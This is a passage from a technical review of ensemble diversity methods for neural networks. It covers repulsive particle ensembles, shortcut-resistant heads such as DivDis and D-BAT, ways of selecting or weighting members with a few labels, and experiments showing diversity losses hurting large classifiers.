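The standard deviation of the two particles is a, and that of the posterior is 1. With the kernel-density rule, a never exceeds 0.53, so two particles always understate the posterior's standard deviation by at least 47%. If the bumps are too wide, the estimated density is too flat to push the particles far apart. If they are too narrow, the particles have almost no effect on each other until they are very close.

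SVGD does better here because the gradients of the two particles point in opposite directions and partly cancel when averaged, which weakens the pull towards zero. This agrees with an experiment by D'Angelo and Fortuin in which SVGD fitted a two-dimensional normal distribution almost perfectly, as did two versions of their own rule that estimate the slope of the density by other methods. But these examples have one peak and very few dimensions, so the problems D'Angelo and Fortuin see in SVGD's averaging hardly arise.

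For neural networks, D'Angelo and Fortuin set the bandwidth h with the median heuristic, which recalculates it during training from the typical distance between particles. If h always equals the distance between the two particles in the example, the particles settle near ±0.43 from any starting distance. They cannot collapse because the bandwidth shrinks as they approach each other, which makes the push stronger. In D'Angelo and Fortuin's experiments, an adaptive bandwidth worked better than a fixed one.

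### Distance between weights is a poor guide

For real networks, the kernel needs a useful measure of similarity, and distance between weights isn't one. Take a network with one input and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input by one weight, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies the outcome by a second weight. The network adds up the two results. Suppose the first unit has weights 2 and 1, and the second has weights −1 and 3:

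| Network | Weights | Distance from the original | Output at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, −1, 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Units swapped | −1, 3, 2, 1 | 5.1 | 3 |
| Last weight changed | 2, 1, −1, −1 | 4 | −1 |

Swapping the units doesn't change the network's output for any input. But a kernel on weights rates the swapped network as less similar to the original than the third network is, even though the third network's output has the opposite sign on all negative inputs. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ equivalent orderings, so repulsion between weights can produce an ensemble of networks that are far apart in weight space but all compute the same function.

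It may also be unnecessary for small ensembles. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (Steger, Knoll and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that random starts are enough to keep a few particles out of the same optimum. But random starts don't ensure that different optima make different predictions.

D'Angelo and Fortuin illustrate the difference with a curve-fitting task in which the training points form two separate clusters. HMC produced many plausible curves between the clusters. Deep ensembles and weight repulsion were too confident there, while repulsion between functions came close to the HMC result.

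### Comparing outputs on chosen inputs

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Function Space Particle Optimization for Bayesian Neural Networks*, moved particle methods from weights to functions because the weight-based versions failed on networks with more weights than they need. Two networks then count as similar if their outputs are similar. No computer can compare outputs on every possible input, so the kernel uses a batch of B inputs, called repulsion inputs. One training step works as follows:

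1. Run every member on a batch of labelled examples and compute how its outputs should change to raise the posterior.
2. Run every member on the repulsion inputs and collect each member's outputs in a vector.
3. Apply the kernel to these vectors and compute how each output should change to move the members apart.
4. Use backpropagation to turn both sets of changes into changes in each member's weights.

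The prior should also be a distribution over functions. If developers specify it through the weights, they need a further approximation to find its slope, which D'Angelo and Fortuin estimate from samples. Developers can avoid this approximation by choosing a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions with a known formula.

A small batch can miss the inputs on which two members differ. If they differ on 5% of inputs, a batch of ten misses all of those inputs 60% of the time, and a batch of 128 does so about 0.1% of the time. The members then appear identical and receive no push, because with this kernel the push on each output is proportional to the current difference.

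Large batches need a wider bandwidth, because squared differences add up over the inputs. If two members' outputs differ by 0.5 on every input and h = 1, the kernel is 0.61 for four inputs but only about 10⁻⁷ for 128. With the larger batch, the members would stop repelling each other. To prevent this, h has to grow with the square root of B. The median heuristic scales h this way automatically.

### Results with separate networks

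D'Angelo and Fortuin compared their methods with ordinary deep ensembles on two image datasets. They trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested whether the ensemble's uncertainty distinguished clothing from MNIST digits. For CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet32 networks and used SVHN's house numbers as the unfamiliar images.

They measured uncertainty in two ways. Entropy depends only on the averaged prediction, so it cannot separate two members that both give a class a probability of 0.5 from two that give it 0.9 and 0.1. Their disagreement score, based on the squared deviation from the average probability, is zero for the first pair and positive for the second. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping predictions by confidence. The table shows the kernel-density versions of their method, with an ensemble whose members used different training settings as a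 further comparison:

| Dataset | Ensemble | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC, entropy | AUC, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary | 91.12% | 0.012 | 0.958 | 0.975 |
| Fashion-MNIST | weight repulsion | 91.24% | 0.014 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Fashion-MNIST | function repulsion | 91.26% | 0.015 | 0.971 | 0.980 |
| Fashion-MNIST | different settings | 91.16% | 0.014 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
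| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 85.55% | 0.049 | 0.843 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-10 | weight repulsion | 85.90% | 0.053 | 0.838 | 0.735 |
| CIFAR-10 | function repulsion | 84.89% | 0.044 | 0.791 | 0.758 |
| CIFAR-10 | different settings | 84.74% | 0.046 | 0.789 | 0.743 |

D'Angelo and Fortuin write that all their methods improve on deep ensembles in accuracy and diversity. The Fashion-MNIST accuracies support this, though the gains are tiny. On CIFAR-10, all three versions of function repulsion were less accurate than the ordinary ensemble. Function repulsion improved the detection of house numbers by disagreement from 0.736 to 0.758, but the ordinary ensemble's entropy detected them better, at 0.843. Varying the training settings, without any repulsion, gave results close to those of function repulsion on both datasets.

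SVGD did well on simple distributions but not on these networks. In weight space, it was less accurate than the kernel-density rule on both datasets. In function space, it was the least accurate method in the comparison, with 89.88% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 84.51% on CIFAR-10.

### Which inputs to repel on

Steger and colleagues blame function repulsion's disappointing results on the inputs chosen for repulsion. D'Angelo and Fortuin used training images, and Wang and colleagues drew inputs from a smoothed version of the training data. The labels already determine the right answer on such inputs, so repulsion there makes members disagree about familiar images and does little to make them disagree about unfamiliar ones. The mix-rate problem is similar: a disagreement loss on source images also pushes members to differ where the correct hypotheses agree.

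To test this, Steger and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, froze it, and replaced its last layer with ten linear heads. They then changed only the repulsion. Their unfamiliar images were small photographs of objects (Tiny ImageNet), scenes (Places365) and house numbers (SVHN). All figures are in per cent, and the last three columns give the AUC for detecting each kind of unfamiliar image:

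| Model and repulsion inputs | Accuracy | Calibration error | Tiny ImageNet | Places365 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.8 | 6.8 | 82.8 | 79.4 | 84.0 |
| Heads, no repulsion | 80.6 | 3.6 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 85.9 |
| Heads, weight repulsion | 80.6 | 3.6 | 82.6 | 78.8 | 85.9 |
| Heads, training images | 80.6 | 6.4 | 57.1 | 57.7 | 45.8 |
| Heads, Tiny ImageNet | 80.5 | 4.1 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 94.3 |
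| Heads, pictures of textures | 80.3 | 4.6 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 96.2 |
| Heads, shuffled patches | 80.6 | 3.7 | 81.2 | 81.3 | 86.1 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 83.3 | 1.7 | 80.7 | 77.7 | 82.3 |

Repulsion on training images made detection of unfamiliar images much worse. Detection of house numbers was worse than chance, so the heads disagreed more about familiar images than about house numbers. Weight repulsion made almost no difference. Repulsion on Tiny ImageNet raised the AUC for house numbers from 85.9% to 94.3%, although house numbers look nothing like the images in Tiny ImageNet. Repulsion on texture images helped even more with house numbers but made the other two kinds of unfamiliar images harder to detect.

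When no suitable images are available, Steger and colleagues recommend cutting training images into patches and shuffling them, which destroys the objects' shapes. This worked moderately well on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it lowered calibration error from 0.97% to between 0.62% and 0.66%, but it lowered the AUC for detecting CIFAR-100 pictures from 89.8% to 86.5% or 82.1%, depending on the patch setting. Shuffled patches are therefore not a reliable substitute for real images from outside the training set.

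The deep ensemble is at a disadvantage in the detection columns because it had no access to the extra pictures and because Steger and colleagues scored it by the disagreement between its members, which they note can detect unfamiliar images less well than other kinds of uncertainty. Their baselines don't include a single network trained to be unsure about the same extra pictures, which would be a useful comparison. The deep ensemble is clearly better than any set of heads in accuracy and calibration.

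Repulsion was most useful for separating unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones, such as a digit that could be a 4 or a 9. An ensemble should be unsure about both, but its members should disagree only about the unfamiliar image. On a mixture of clear and ambiguous digits, five separate networks distinguished unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones with an AUC of 93.9%, and ten heads without repulsion reached 96.2%. Adding repulsion on EMNIST, which includes handwritten letters, raised the heads' AUC to 99.5%, even though the unfamiliar test images did not come from EMNIST.

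### Repulsion on features and input gradients

*Feature Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles* (Yashima, Suzuki and colleagues, 2022) pushes members' internal features apart, rather than their weights or outputs, so that each member learns to use different aspects of the data. Each member has its own feature network, but all share the final linear layer. Sharing this layer makes the comparison meaningful, because a member with its own final layer could hold the same features in a different order and undo the change in that layer.

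Yashima and colleagues report significantly better accuracy, uncertainty estimates and robustness than with deep ensembles, weight repulsion or function repulsion. However, the kernel can still push members' features apart without changing any predictions. If a network has 512 features and ten classes, its final layer responds to at most ten directions in feature space, so members could differ along the other 502 and give identical answers.

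*Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2023) introduces FoRDE, which pushes members apart by comparing their input gradients, the quantity that Ross and colleagues used to make members locally independent. This makes training images more suitable as repulsion inputs, because members can differ in their gradients without contradicting the labels. On a one-dimensional regression task, FoRDE produced higher uncertainty than other deep and repulsive ensembles. Like other gradient penalties, it has the weakness that members can differ along directions in which real images never vary.

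### Costs and recent uses

Developers can train the members of a deep ensemble one at a time or on separate machines. With repulsion, all members must train together and exchange weights, features, outputs or gradients at every step. Function repulsion also requires processing a second batch of inputs. Repulsion on input gradients slows each step because it requires differentiating those gradients again with respect to the weights. Feature repulsion still needs a separate feature network for each member, and Yashima and colleagues leave making the repulsion term more efficient for distributed training to future work.

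Last-layer repulsion trains far fewer weights, only n × (F × C + C) for n heads with F features and C classes. Ten heads with 640 features and 100 classes have 641,000 weights in total, while a Wide ResNet of the size used for CIFAR-100 has about 36 million.

Klein, who also co-authored the paper by Steger and colleagues, measured how quickly such ensembles run on small ARM processors in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025). With LeNet-5 on one processor, a batch of 128 images took 7.9 milliseconds for ten heads and 81.7 for ten separate networks. A single network took 8.2 milliseconds, so the extra heads added almost no time. For a tiny regression network, where the heads accounted for most of the computation, ten heads were only 3.4 times as fast as ten networks.

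Klein also found repulsive heads harder to tune than deep ensembles. On a noisy sine curve, deep ensembles worked reliably with several activation functions, the nonlinear functions inside a network. The repulsive heads needed one particular activation function and careful settings for both the repulsion and a second term that controls the estimated noise.

A 2026 study in astronomy found little benefit from repulsion between separate networks. Telescope software subtracts an old image of the sky from a new one to find objects that have changed, such as supernovae, but most of the spots it finds are artefacts. Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, trained networks to tell the two apart and tested them on 4,820 detections that they had labelled by hand:

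| Method | Cross-entropy | Calibration error | Correlation of uncertainty with signal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.453 | 0.063 | – |
| Dropout at test time | 0.334 | 0.041 | −0.239 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.314 | 0.054 | −0.290 |
| Repulsive ensemble | 0.308 | 0.051 | −0.271 |
| Two networks with dropout | 0.292 | 0.038 | −0.296 |

A good method should be less certain when the signal is weak, so a more negative correlation is better. The repulsive ensemble did slightly better than the deep ensemble on the first two measures and slightly worse on the third, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. A pair of networks that selected reliable training examples for each other and used dropout at test time did better on all three, and took less computation to train than a large ensemble.

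### The posterior sets the spread

It is tempting to conclude that an ensemble must be diverse if its training rule is Bayesian. But the rule aims for the spread of the posterior, and the posterior can be narrow or favour a single hypothesis. For a digit reader and an object reader trained on MNIST-CIFAR,

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the labels under the digit reader / probability of the labels under the object reader)

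If both readers fit the source labels equally well, the ratio in brackets is 1 and the data leave the prior odds unchanged. Suppose the prior favours digit readers by 99 to 1. An ensemble of ten independent draws from the posterior then has a 90% chance of containing only digit readers. A better approximation of the posterior would not help, because the posterior itself has 99% of its probability on the shortcut. Repulsion could make the members respond differently to unusual handwriting, for example, while all of them still ignored the object.

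In practice the data may favour the shortcut too, because the object predicts the source labels slightly less well than the digit does. If the average loss is 0.01 for the digit reader and 0.15 for the object reader, the difference over 50,000 images is 7,000, which multiplies the odds in favour of the digit by e⁷⁰⁰⁰. No reasonable prior could make up for that. An object reader that also memorised the labels of the images it got wrong would avoid this penalty, but then the prior would have to make such a complicated function plausible.

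It is less clear how strongly the usual priors favour shortcuts. Shah and colleagues measured simplicity bias in trained networks, and some of that bias may come from training rather than the prior. But developers mostly choose Gaussian priors on weights for convenience, so there is no reason to expect such a prior to give the intended feature a reasonable share of the probability.

The experiments also suggest that much of the diversity in repulsive ensembles doesn't come from the posterior. A given network, prior and training set have only one posterior, so with exact inference the choice of repulsion inputs would make no difference. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, changing those inputs moved the AUC for house numbers from 45.8% to 94.3%. The strength of the repulsion also affects diversity. With many particles, multiplying the repulsion by γ makes their distribution approach the posterior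 raised to the power 1/γ, which is flatter than the true posterior if γ is above 1. Klein used a strength of 1,000 for the sine curve. Unless the code scaled the two terms differently, those heads were far more spread out than samples from the posterior would be.

Someone who suspects a shortcut might want this extra spread. Function repulsion on unlabelled target images works much like a disagreement loss, but the kernel makes the push strongest on images where members already differ and lets it fade once their outputs are far enough apart. Members therefore don't have to contradict each other on every image, so the method might tolerate a low mix rate better than D-BAT does, though only an experiment with a known shortcut could confirm this. The feature network would have to train along with the heads, because heads can't learn about the object from a frozen network that ignores it.

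## Selecting or combining the trained members

When ensemble members disagree, the user still needs a way to decide which answer to use. Deep ensembles average their members' predictions, but if one member has learned the intended feature and another has learned the shortcut, their predictions cancel out on the inputs where the shortcut misleads.

Averaging can also favor the shortcut, because a member that uses an easy feature is probably more confident than one that uses a hard feature. Suppose a picture shows a zero above a truck, and the object reader gives "truck" a probability of 0.9 while the digit reader gives it 0.01. The average is 0.455, so the ensemble wrongly predicts "car".

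The user can select one member, weight the members unequally, or abstain when they disagree, instead of averaging their predictions. Selection and weighting require some information about the target data that the source labels don't contain.

### When averaging still helps

The average of two D-BAT members was less accurate than the better of the two on Camelyon17 but more accurate on Office-Home. Pagliardini and colleagues found the same pattern when the unlabelled images did not come from the target distribution. The average scored 85.9% on Camelyon17, against 88.8% for the better member, and 54.5% on Office-Home, against 51.7%.

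*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) argues that averaging can help even when members rely on shortcuts, as long as the shortcuts differ. Suppose five members each follow a different shortcut, and each shortcut gives the wrong answer on 30% of target inputs, independently of the others. A majority vote is then wrong on only 16% of inputs. But if each shortcut is wrong on 60% of inputs, the vote is wrong on 68%, which is worse than using a single member.

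Outside a benchmark, someone has to find the best member, but published accuracies for "the best member" often assume it is already known. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) calls this oracle selection, and compares it with averaging the members' probabilities and with averaging their weights into a single network.

### Picking a head with a few labels

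After training heads to fit the source labels and make independent predictions on target data, DivDis selects one of them in three steps:

1. For every unlabelled target input, add up the differences between the heads' predictions over all pairs of heads.
2. Ask a person to label the m inputs with the largest totals.
3. Keep the head that gets the most of these labels right.

This method, called active querying, saves labels because inputs on which the heads agree cannot show which head is better. Suppose two heads choose between two classes, differ on a share d of target inputs, and the first head is right on a share q of those. The first head's accuracy then exceeds the second's by d(2q − 1). If d is 0.1, nine out of ten randomly chosen labels don't help decide which head to keep.

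Lee and colleagues compared active and random querying on MNIST-CIFAR. One actively chosen label was enough to find the better head, while random querying needed about 32. However, random querying lets people label the inputs before the heads are trained, which is a practical advantage.

DivDis uses 16 labels by default. On the versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with a complete spurious correlation, Lee and colleagues report that it did better with four target labels than two other methods did with 128. One trained on the ordinary training set plus labelled examples that contradict the shortcut. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting, retrained only the network's last layer on a set with equal numbers from each subgroup. However, DivDis also trained on unlabelled target images, which the other two did not use, so the comparison does not isolate the value of a label.

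Labels can be wrong, and one label leaves no room for error. Suppose one of two heads is right wherever they disagree, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A majority over the labels picks the wrong head with these probabilities:

| Labels on disputed inputs | Probability of picking the wrong head |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% |

Real heads are harder to tell apart. If the labels favour the better head on only 70% of disputed inputs, a choice based on 16 labels is still wrong about 5% of the time, counting half of the ties as mistakes.

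The inputs with the largest totals are also atypical, because they are where the heads are most confident in opposite directions. The head that does best on them could do worse than the others on milder disagreements. If at least 16 labels are available, it seems safer to use some of them on inputs drawn at random from all the disputed ones.

### How many labels random querying needs

For randomly drawn labels, Lee and colleagues prove that the following number is enough to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

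m = 2 × log(2N/δ) / Δ²

Here Δ is the difference between the error rates of the best two heads. The best head is sure to look best if every head's measured error is within Δ/2 of its true error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true average, limits the probability that any of the N measurements is further off. For a 95% chance of success, the formula gives:

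| Gap between the best two heads | 2 heads | 20 heads | 100 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 36 | 54 | 67 |
| 25 points | 141 | 214 | 266 |
| 10 points | 877 | 1,337 | 1,659 |

The number of labels needed to identify the best head grows only logarithmically with the number of heads, but it quadruples when the gap between the best and second-best heads halves. Extra heads can still require many more labels if some are near copies of the best one, since that shrinks the gap. But picking the second-best head by mistake then does little harm, because it is almost as good.

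The bound is conservative. On MNIST-CIFAR, the selected head classified just over 75% of target images correctly, and a classifier that used only the digit would get 50% right. With these accuracies, the formula gives a requirement of up to 141 labels, but about 32 were enough. The bound does not apply to active querying, because actively queried labels are not a random sample.

### Inspecting the heads without target labels

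A person can sometimes select a head by looking at which parts of an image it uses. Grad-CAM highlighted the digit for one DivDis head and the object for the other, and Lee and colleagues note that a single source image was enough to tell the heads apart. If people have already outlined the objects in a dataset, software could compare the highlighted region with the outline.

This needs no target labels, but it requires someone who knows the intended feature, and that feature must occupy its own part of the image. A heat map cannot show, for example, whether a head classifies a red square by its colour or its shape.

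### When no head has learned the intended feature

Users can only use labels to choose among the heads already trained. On the four-picture images, the better of two DivDis heads classified the CIFAR-10 picture with 51.5% accuracy. If that picture is the intended feature, the user gets a head that performs close to chance, however many labels they collect. Selecting from an ordinary Waterbirds ensemble failed for the same reason.

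Active querying can hide this problem. With two heads and two classes, exactly one head is right on every disputed input, so after one label one of them has a perfect score even if both are useless. A score of nine to seven after 16 labels is a warning that both may be poor. Even a clear win doesn't show how often both heads make the same mistake. The user needs a separate random sample of target labels to learn whether the winner is good enough. If it isn't, the remedy is to train again, perhaps with other unlabelled data or a different pretrained network.

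### Weighting the members

Selection discards every member but one. A gentler option is to shift weight towards the members that do well on target labels. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, call their version HyRe. It starts with equal weights and then sets

weight of member k ∝ exp(−total loss of member k on the target labels)

For classification, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If one of two members is right on every disputed input, its weight is 0.73 after one label, 0.95 after three and 0.99 after five.

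Cross-entropy would make the update an ordinary application of Bayes' rule, but one wrong label could ruin the update. Suppose a label is wrong, and one head gives the true class a probability of 0.999 while the other gives it 0.001. Cross-entropy would move the odds towards the wrong head by a factor of 999, compared with only 2.7 for the 0–1 loss. Lee, Williams and colleagues found that cross-entropy made the results worse.

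HyRe can only mix the predictions its members already make. In a synthetic test, it beat fine-tuning when labels were scarce, but fine-tuning overtook it as labels accumulated. On three regression datasets with a distribution shift, it lowered the error of several kinds of ensemble by at most 6%. This small gain suggests that no mix of those members would have been much more accurate than their average.

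Similar updates help people choose a model from a large existing collection. In *All models are wrong, some are useful*, Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024) tested a method on more than 1,500 pretrained classifiers. It needed up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest alternative to find the best one. Their rule multiplies a model's probability of being best by (1 − ε)/ε for every correct answer, where ε is a setting. When ε is about 0.27, this factor is 2.7 and the weights match those of HyRe with 0–1 loss.

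Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, choose more carefully which examples to label. Their method, CODA, estimates which classes each model confuses, calculates the probability that each model is best, and requests the label expected to most reduce uncertainty about which model is best. Across 26 selection tasks, it needed fewer than 25 labels more than half the time to find a model within one point of the best.

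CODA would need care when most members rely on a shortcut, because its starting estimates treat the models' consensus as the correct answer. If nine members rely on the digit and one relies on the object, the one that relies on the object starts with the worst rating, and the labels have to correct it.

### Abstaining when members differ

Without any target labels, the ensemble can answer when its members agree and refer the other inputs to a person. For example, if half the pictures are mismatched, the digit reader and an object reader with 95% accuracy agree on half of all the pictures, and their shared answer is right on 95% of those. On the other half, averaging their predictions would be little better than guessing.

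Whether to refer disputed inputs depends on the loss assigned to a referral. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and the ensemble can only guess between two answers on disputed inputs, answering has an average loss of 0.5, so referring is better when its loss is below 0.5. The rule doesn't help when all the members rely on the same shortcut, because they then agree and the ensemble answers.

Abstention can also help the user select a member. Each referral produces a label for a disputed input, the kind of label that active querying would request. After a few referrals, the user may know which member to keep and can then refer fewer inputs.

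### When people disagree about the labels

Some tasks have no single right answer, because people can disagree about the same input for good reasons. If three of five people find a message offensive, a prediction of 60% describes their views better than a confident "yes". Averaging members that reflect different people's judgements would keep that information, while selecting one member would discard it. *Diverging Preferences*, an analysis of datasets in which people compare responses, attributes most disagreements to causes such as vague tasks and differing tastes in style rather than to noise.

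Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026), in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, learn ensemble weights for such data. They train up to ten text classifiers, for instance by giving each one a randomly chosen person's label for every text. They then freeze the classifiers and learn how many to use and how to weight them. The loss rewards correct majority labels and a close match to the shares of people choosing each label. It also includes this diversity term:

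s × λ × sum over all pairs of wₖ × wₗ × (distance between the predictions of k and l)

Setting s to −1 rewards disagreement, and setting it to +1 penalises disagreement. Because the members are frozen, the term can only move weight between them. If two members give the label "offensive" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is largest when each has half the weight and zero when one has all of it. Setting s to −1 therefore pushes the ensemble towards averaging the members, and +1 pushes it towards selecting one.

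The learned weights helped more clearly than the diversity term. They gave lower cross-entropy than equal weights in all eight comparisons, by 0.0005 to 0.56. The full method also had lower cross-entropy than an earlier ensemble method on all four datasets, though its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on the majority labels, was slightly lower on each.

Cui and colleagues emphasise that the diversity term with s = −1 reduced cross-entropy by 0.099 on average. The whole reduction came from one dataset of tweets about Brexit, where cross-entropy fell by 0.428. It rose by about 0.01 on average across the other three datasets. The sign has no effect in the baseline runs, where λ = 0, yet their average cross-entropy was 0.424 for s = +1 and 0.532 for s = −1. With the term switched on, the two signs gave 0.435 and 0.432. The apparent benefit may therefore be mostly variation between runs.

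Cui and colleagues choose the sign using validation data. They acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish real differences of opinion from careless or sparse labelling. Telling them apart requires someone to look at the disputed examples.

To serve one person rather than describe a group, the weights can be set using that person's labels. Lee, Williams and colleagues applied HyRe to a reward model, which predicts which of two responses people would prefer. With equal weights, the model agreed with harmlessness judgements 50.9% of the time. Reweighting on harmlessness examples raised this to 57.7% but lowered agreement with helpfulness judgements from 66.3% to 64.2%. A model fine-tuned on harmlessness reached 73.3%, so the heads captured only part of what the harmlessness judgements required.

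## What happens with larger networks and language models

A diversity loss that works on small networks can fail on larger ones in three ways. The members may keep making the same predictions, they may make different predictions but still fail on the same inputs, or their errors may become less correlated without improving the ensemble.

A drop in error correlation can therefore be misleading. Suppose two classifiers fail on the same 5% of inputs, and a diversity loss then makes each fail on a different additional 5%. Their error correlation falls from 1 to 0.44. But both still fail on the original 5%, and they now disagree on another 10% of all inputs, which both used to get right.

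### Encouraging diversity in small and large classifiers

Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers to see whether encouraging diversity still helps when the members are large. Each ensemble had four members (three on ImageNet), all with the same architecture. The small networks were ResNet-8 and LeNet, and the large ones included ResNet-18, VGG-11, WideResNet and DenseNet.

They added one of four measures of diversity to the training loss:

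- the variance of the probabilities that members give to the correct class
- the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each member and the average of the others
- the Jensen–Shannon divergence among all members at once
- the Jensen gap.

Reversing the sign of the term pulls members together instead of pushing them apart. With the Jensen gap, the loss is the same mix of ensemble loss and average member loss that Buschjäger and colleagues used, so λ can again stand for its strength. Compared with ordinary independent training, test accuracy changed as follows:

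| Networks | Diversity | Ensembles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | encouraged | 86 | 73% improved |
| Large | encouraged | 134 | 61% got worse, 29% did not change significantly |
| Small | discouraged | 82 | 56% got worse, 40% did not change, 4% improved |
| Large | discouraged | 149 | 74% stayed about the same or improved |

On ImageNet, three ResNet-18s reached 71.49% accuracy with ordinary training, 71.10% at λ = 0.5 and 70.16% at λ = 0.9. Training them to agree slightly more, with λ = −0.1, gave 71.37%.

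The percentages in the table cover every strength Abe and colleagues tried, so they depend partly on how many of those strengths were high. About 10% of the ensembles of large networks improved. Still, the contrast with small networks is large, and it also appeared in cross-entropy, in calibration and on CIFAR10.1, a newer test set for CIFAR-10. For fully connected networks on tabular data, medium-sized members gave results between those of small and large ones.

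In ensembles of both small and large networks, members differed more on test images when the diversity term encouraged it. The ensembles of large networks failed because the average member's loss rose by more than the diversity did.

### Why diversity costs confident classifiers more

Large classifiers are correct and very confident on most inputs, and any added diversity on those inputs does harm. Suppose two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.99. Neither probability can rise above 1, so the members can differ noticeably only if one probability falls. If one drops to 0.7, the Jensen gap rises from 0 to 0.015, but the average member's loss rises from 0.01 to 0.18 and the ensemble's loss from 0.01 to 0.17.

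A diversity term would avoid this damage if it acted only on inputs the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, but nobody can identify those test inputs in advance. The earlier check on the most disputed images showed that most of the added disagreement fell on images an ordinary ensemble classified correctly. Abe and colleagues found this for small networks and random forests too, but those models have fewer confident, correct predictions to lose.

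Two further experiments support this explanation. In regression, errors in opposite directions can cancel, and encouraging diversity improved ensembles of large regression networks. Encouraging diversity also did less harm to large classifiers trained with label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1 to discourage extreme confidence.

It is less clear why training large networks to agree is harmless. Abe and colleagues suggest that it reduces the variation between training runs, much as making each network larger does, but they do not test this hypothesis.

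### Stronger members or more varied ones

Developers can also get variety without a special loss by combining networks with different architectures or training methods. Abe and colleagues tested this with 304 independently trained networks, covering 31 architectures for CIFAR-10 and 92 for ImageNet. They formed 1,477 mixed ensembles of four networks with similar performance, and 25 ensembles of four networks sharing one architecture.

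When their members had the same average loss, mixed ensembles did slightly better than ensembles of copies. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which made nearly identical predictions. The same was true on two shifted test sets, CINIC-10 and ImageNet-C. Combining different architectures also added less variety as the networks improved. On a fixed budget, better members would therefore help more than more varied ones.

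Random forests showed the opposite pattern, since the best forest was also the most diverse. Abe and colleagues observed the switch between the two patterns when they trained simpler classifiers on random features of MNIST digits and gradually increased the number of features. Diversity rose until each classifier had just enough features to fit its training set perfectly, and then fell, while the ensemble improved throughout. ResNets of increasing width and depth followed a similar course, although the turning point was harder to locate.

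These results are strong evidence against using a diversity term to lower the average error of a large classifier. They are much weaker evidence about whether such a term helps an ensemble cover rival hypotheses. The training-loss experiments used labelled source images, on which a digit reader and an object reader agree, and did not use target labels to pick a member. A member that uses a harder and slightly less predictive feature looks weak when judged by average performance, even if it is the one worth keeping when the shortcut fails. In their review of earlier methods, Abe and colleagues make an exception for those that use additional training data, some of which reported significant gains.

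### Disagreement on hard training images

DivDis and D-BAT need images that break the shortcut, and for a dataset as varied as ImageNet it is hard to say what those would be. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues use hard training images instead. Members learn every label as usual, but D-BAT's agreement loss also acts on each training image with the weight

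ensemble loss on the image / (average ensemble loss in the batch)²

If four images have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6, their average is 0.5 and their weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 6.4, so most of the push towards disagreement falls on the last image. Early in training, when all four losses might be ten times as large, the weights would be a tenth as large. This delays the push until the ensemble's losses are a better guide to which images are hard.

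Comparing every pair of members becomes slow as the ensemble grows, because five members form 10 pairs and 50 members form 1,225. The method instead compares one random pair per batch. It also freezes most of a pretrained vision transformer and trains only the last two layers for each member. For five members, one pass through the data took 53 seconds with random pairs and 585 seconds with all pairs.

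Training takes longer with more members, although Rubinstein and colleagues claim that the compute it needs no longer depends on the size of the ensemble. A pass with 50 members took 2,189 seconds, about 41 times as long as with five, so only the number of comparisons stays constant.

The next table gives the percentage accuracy of ensembles that average their members' logits. ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier networks got wrong, ImageNet-R contains drawings and other renditions, and the last column uses the most heavily corrupted images in ImageNet-C. DivDis and D-BAT trained their members to disagree on unlabelled ImageNet-R images.

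| Method | Members | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 85.4 | 37.9 | 44.7 | 38.5 |
| Random starts | 5 | 85.4 | 39.9 | 46.3 | 38.6 |
| Different training settings | 5 | 85.4 | 39.9 | 46.5 | 39.0 |
| DivDis | 5 | 85.1 | 36.3 | 41.8 | 40.2 |
| D-BAT | 5 | 85.1 | 37.8 | 45.2 | 40.3 |
| Hard images | 5 | 85.3 | 43.0 | 48.7 | 40.7 |
| Random starts | 50 | 85.5 | 38.8 | 45.8 | 38.5 |
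| Different training settings | 50 | 85.5 | 42.5 | 48.5 | 39.0 |
| Hard images | 50 | 83.6 | 50.6 | 53.8 | 39.3 |

With five members, the method scored about three points higher on ImageNet-A than random starts did and lost almost nothing on ordinary images. With 50 members, it gained nearly 12 points on ImageNet-A but lost about two on ImageNet.

Rubinstein and colleagues attribute the gains to ensemble members that rely less on spurious features. If so, at least one member should do much better than an ordinary network, but the best of the 50 reached only 39.0% on ImageNet-A and 45.8% on ImageNet-R. The gain appeared only after averaging the members' outputs, so it looks more like ordinary cancellation of errors than the discovery of a better feature.

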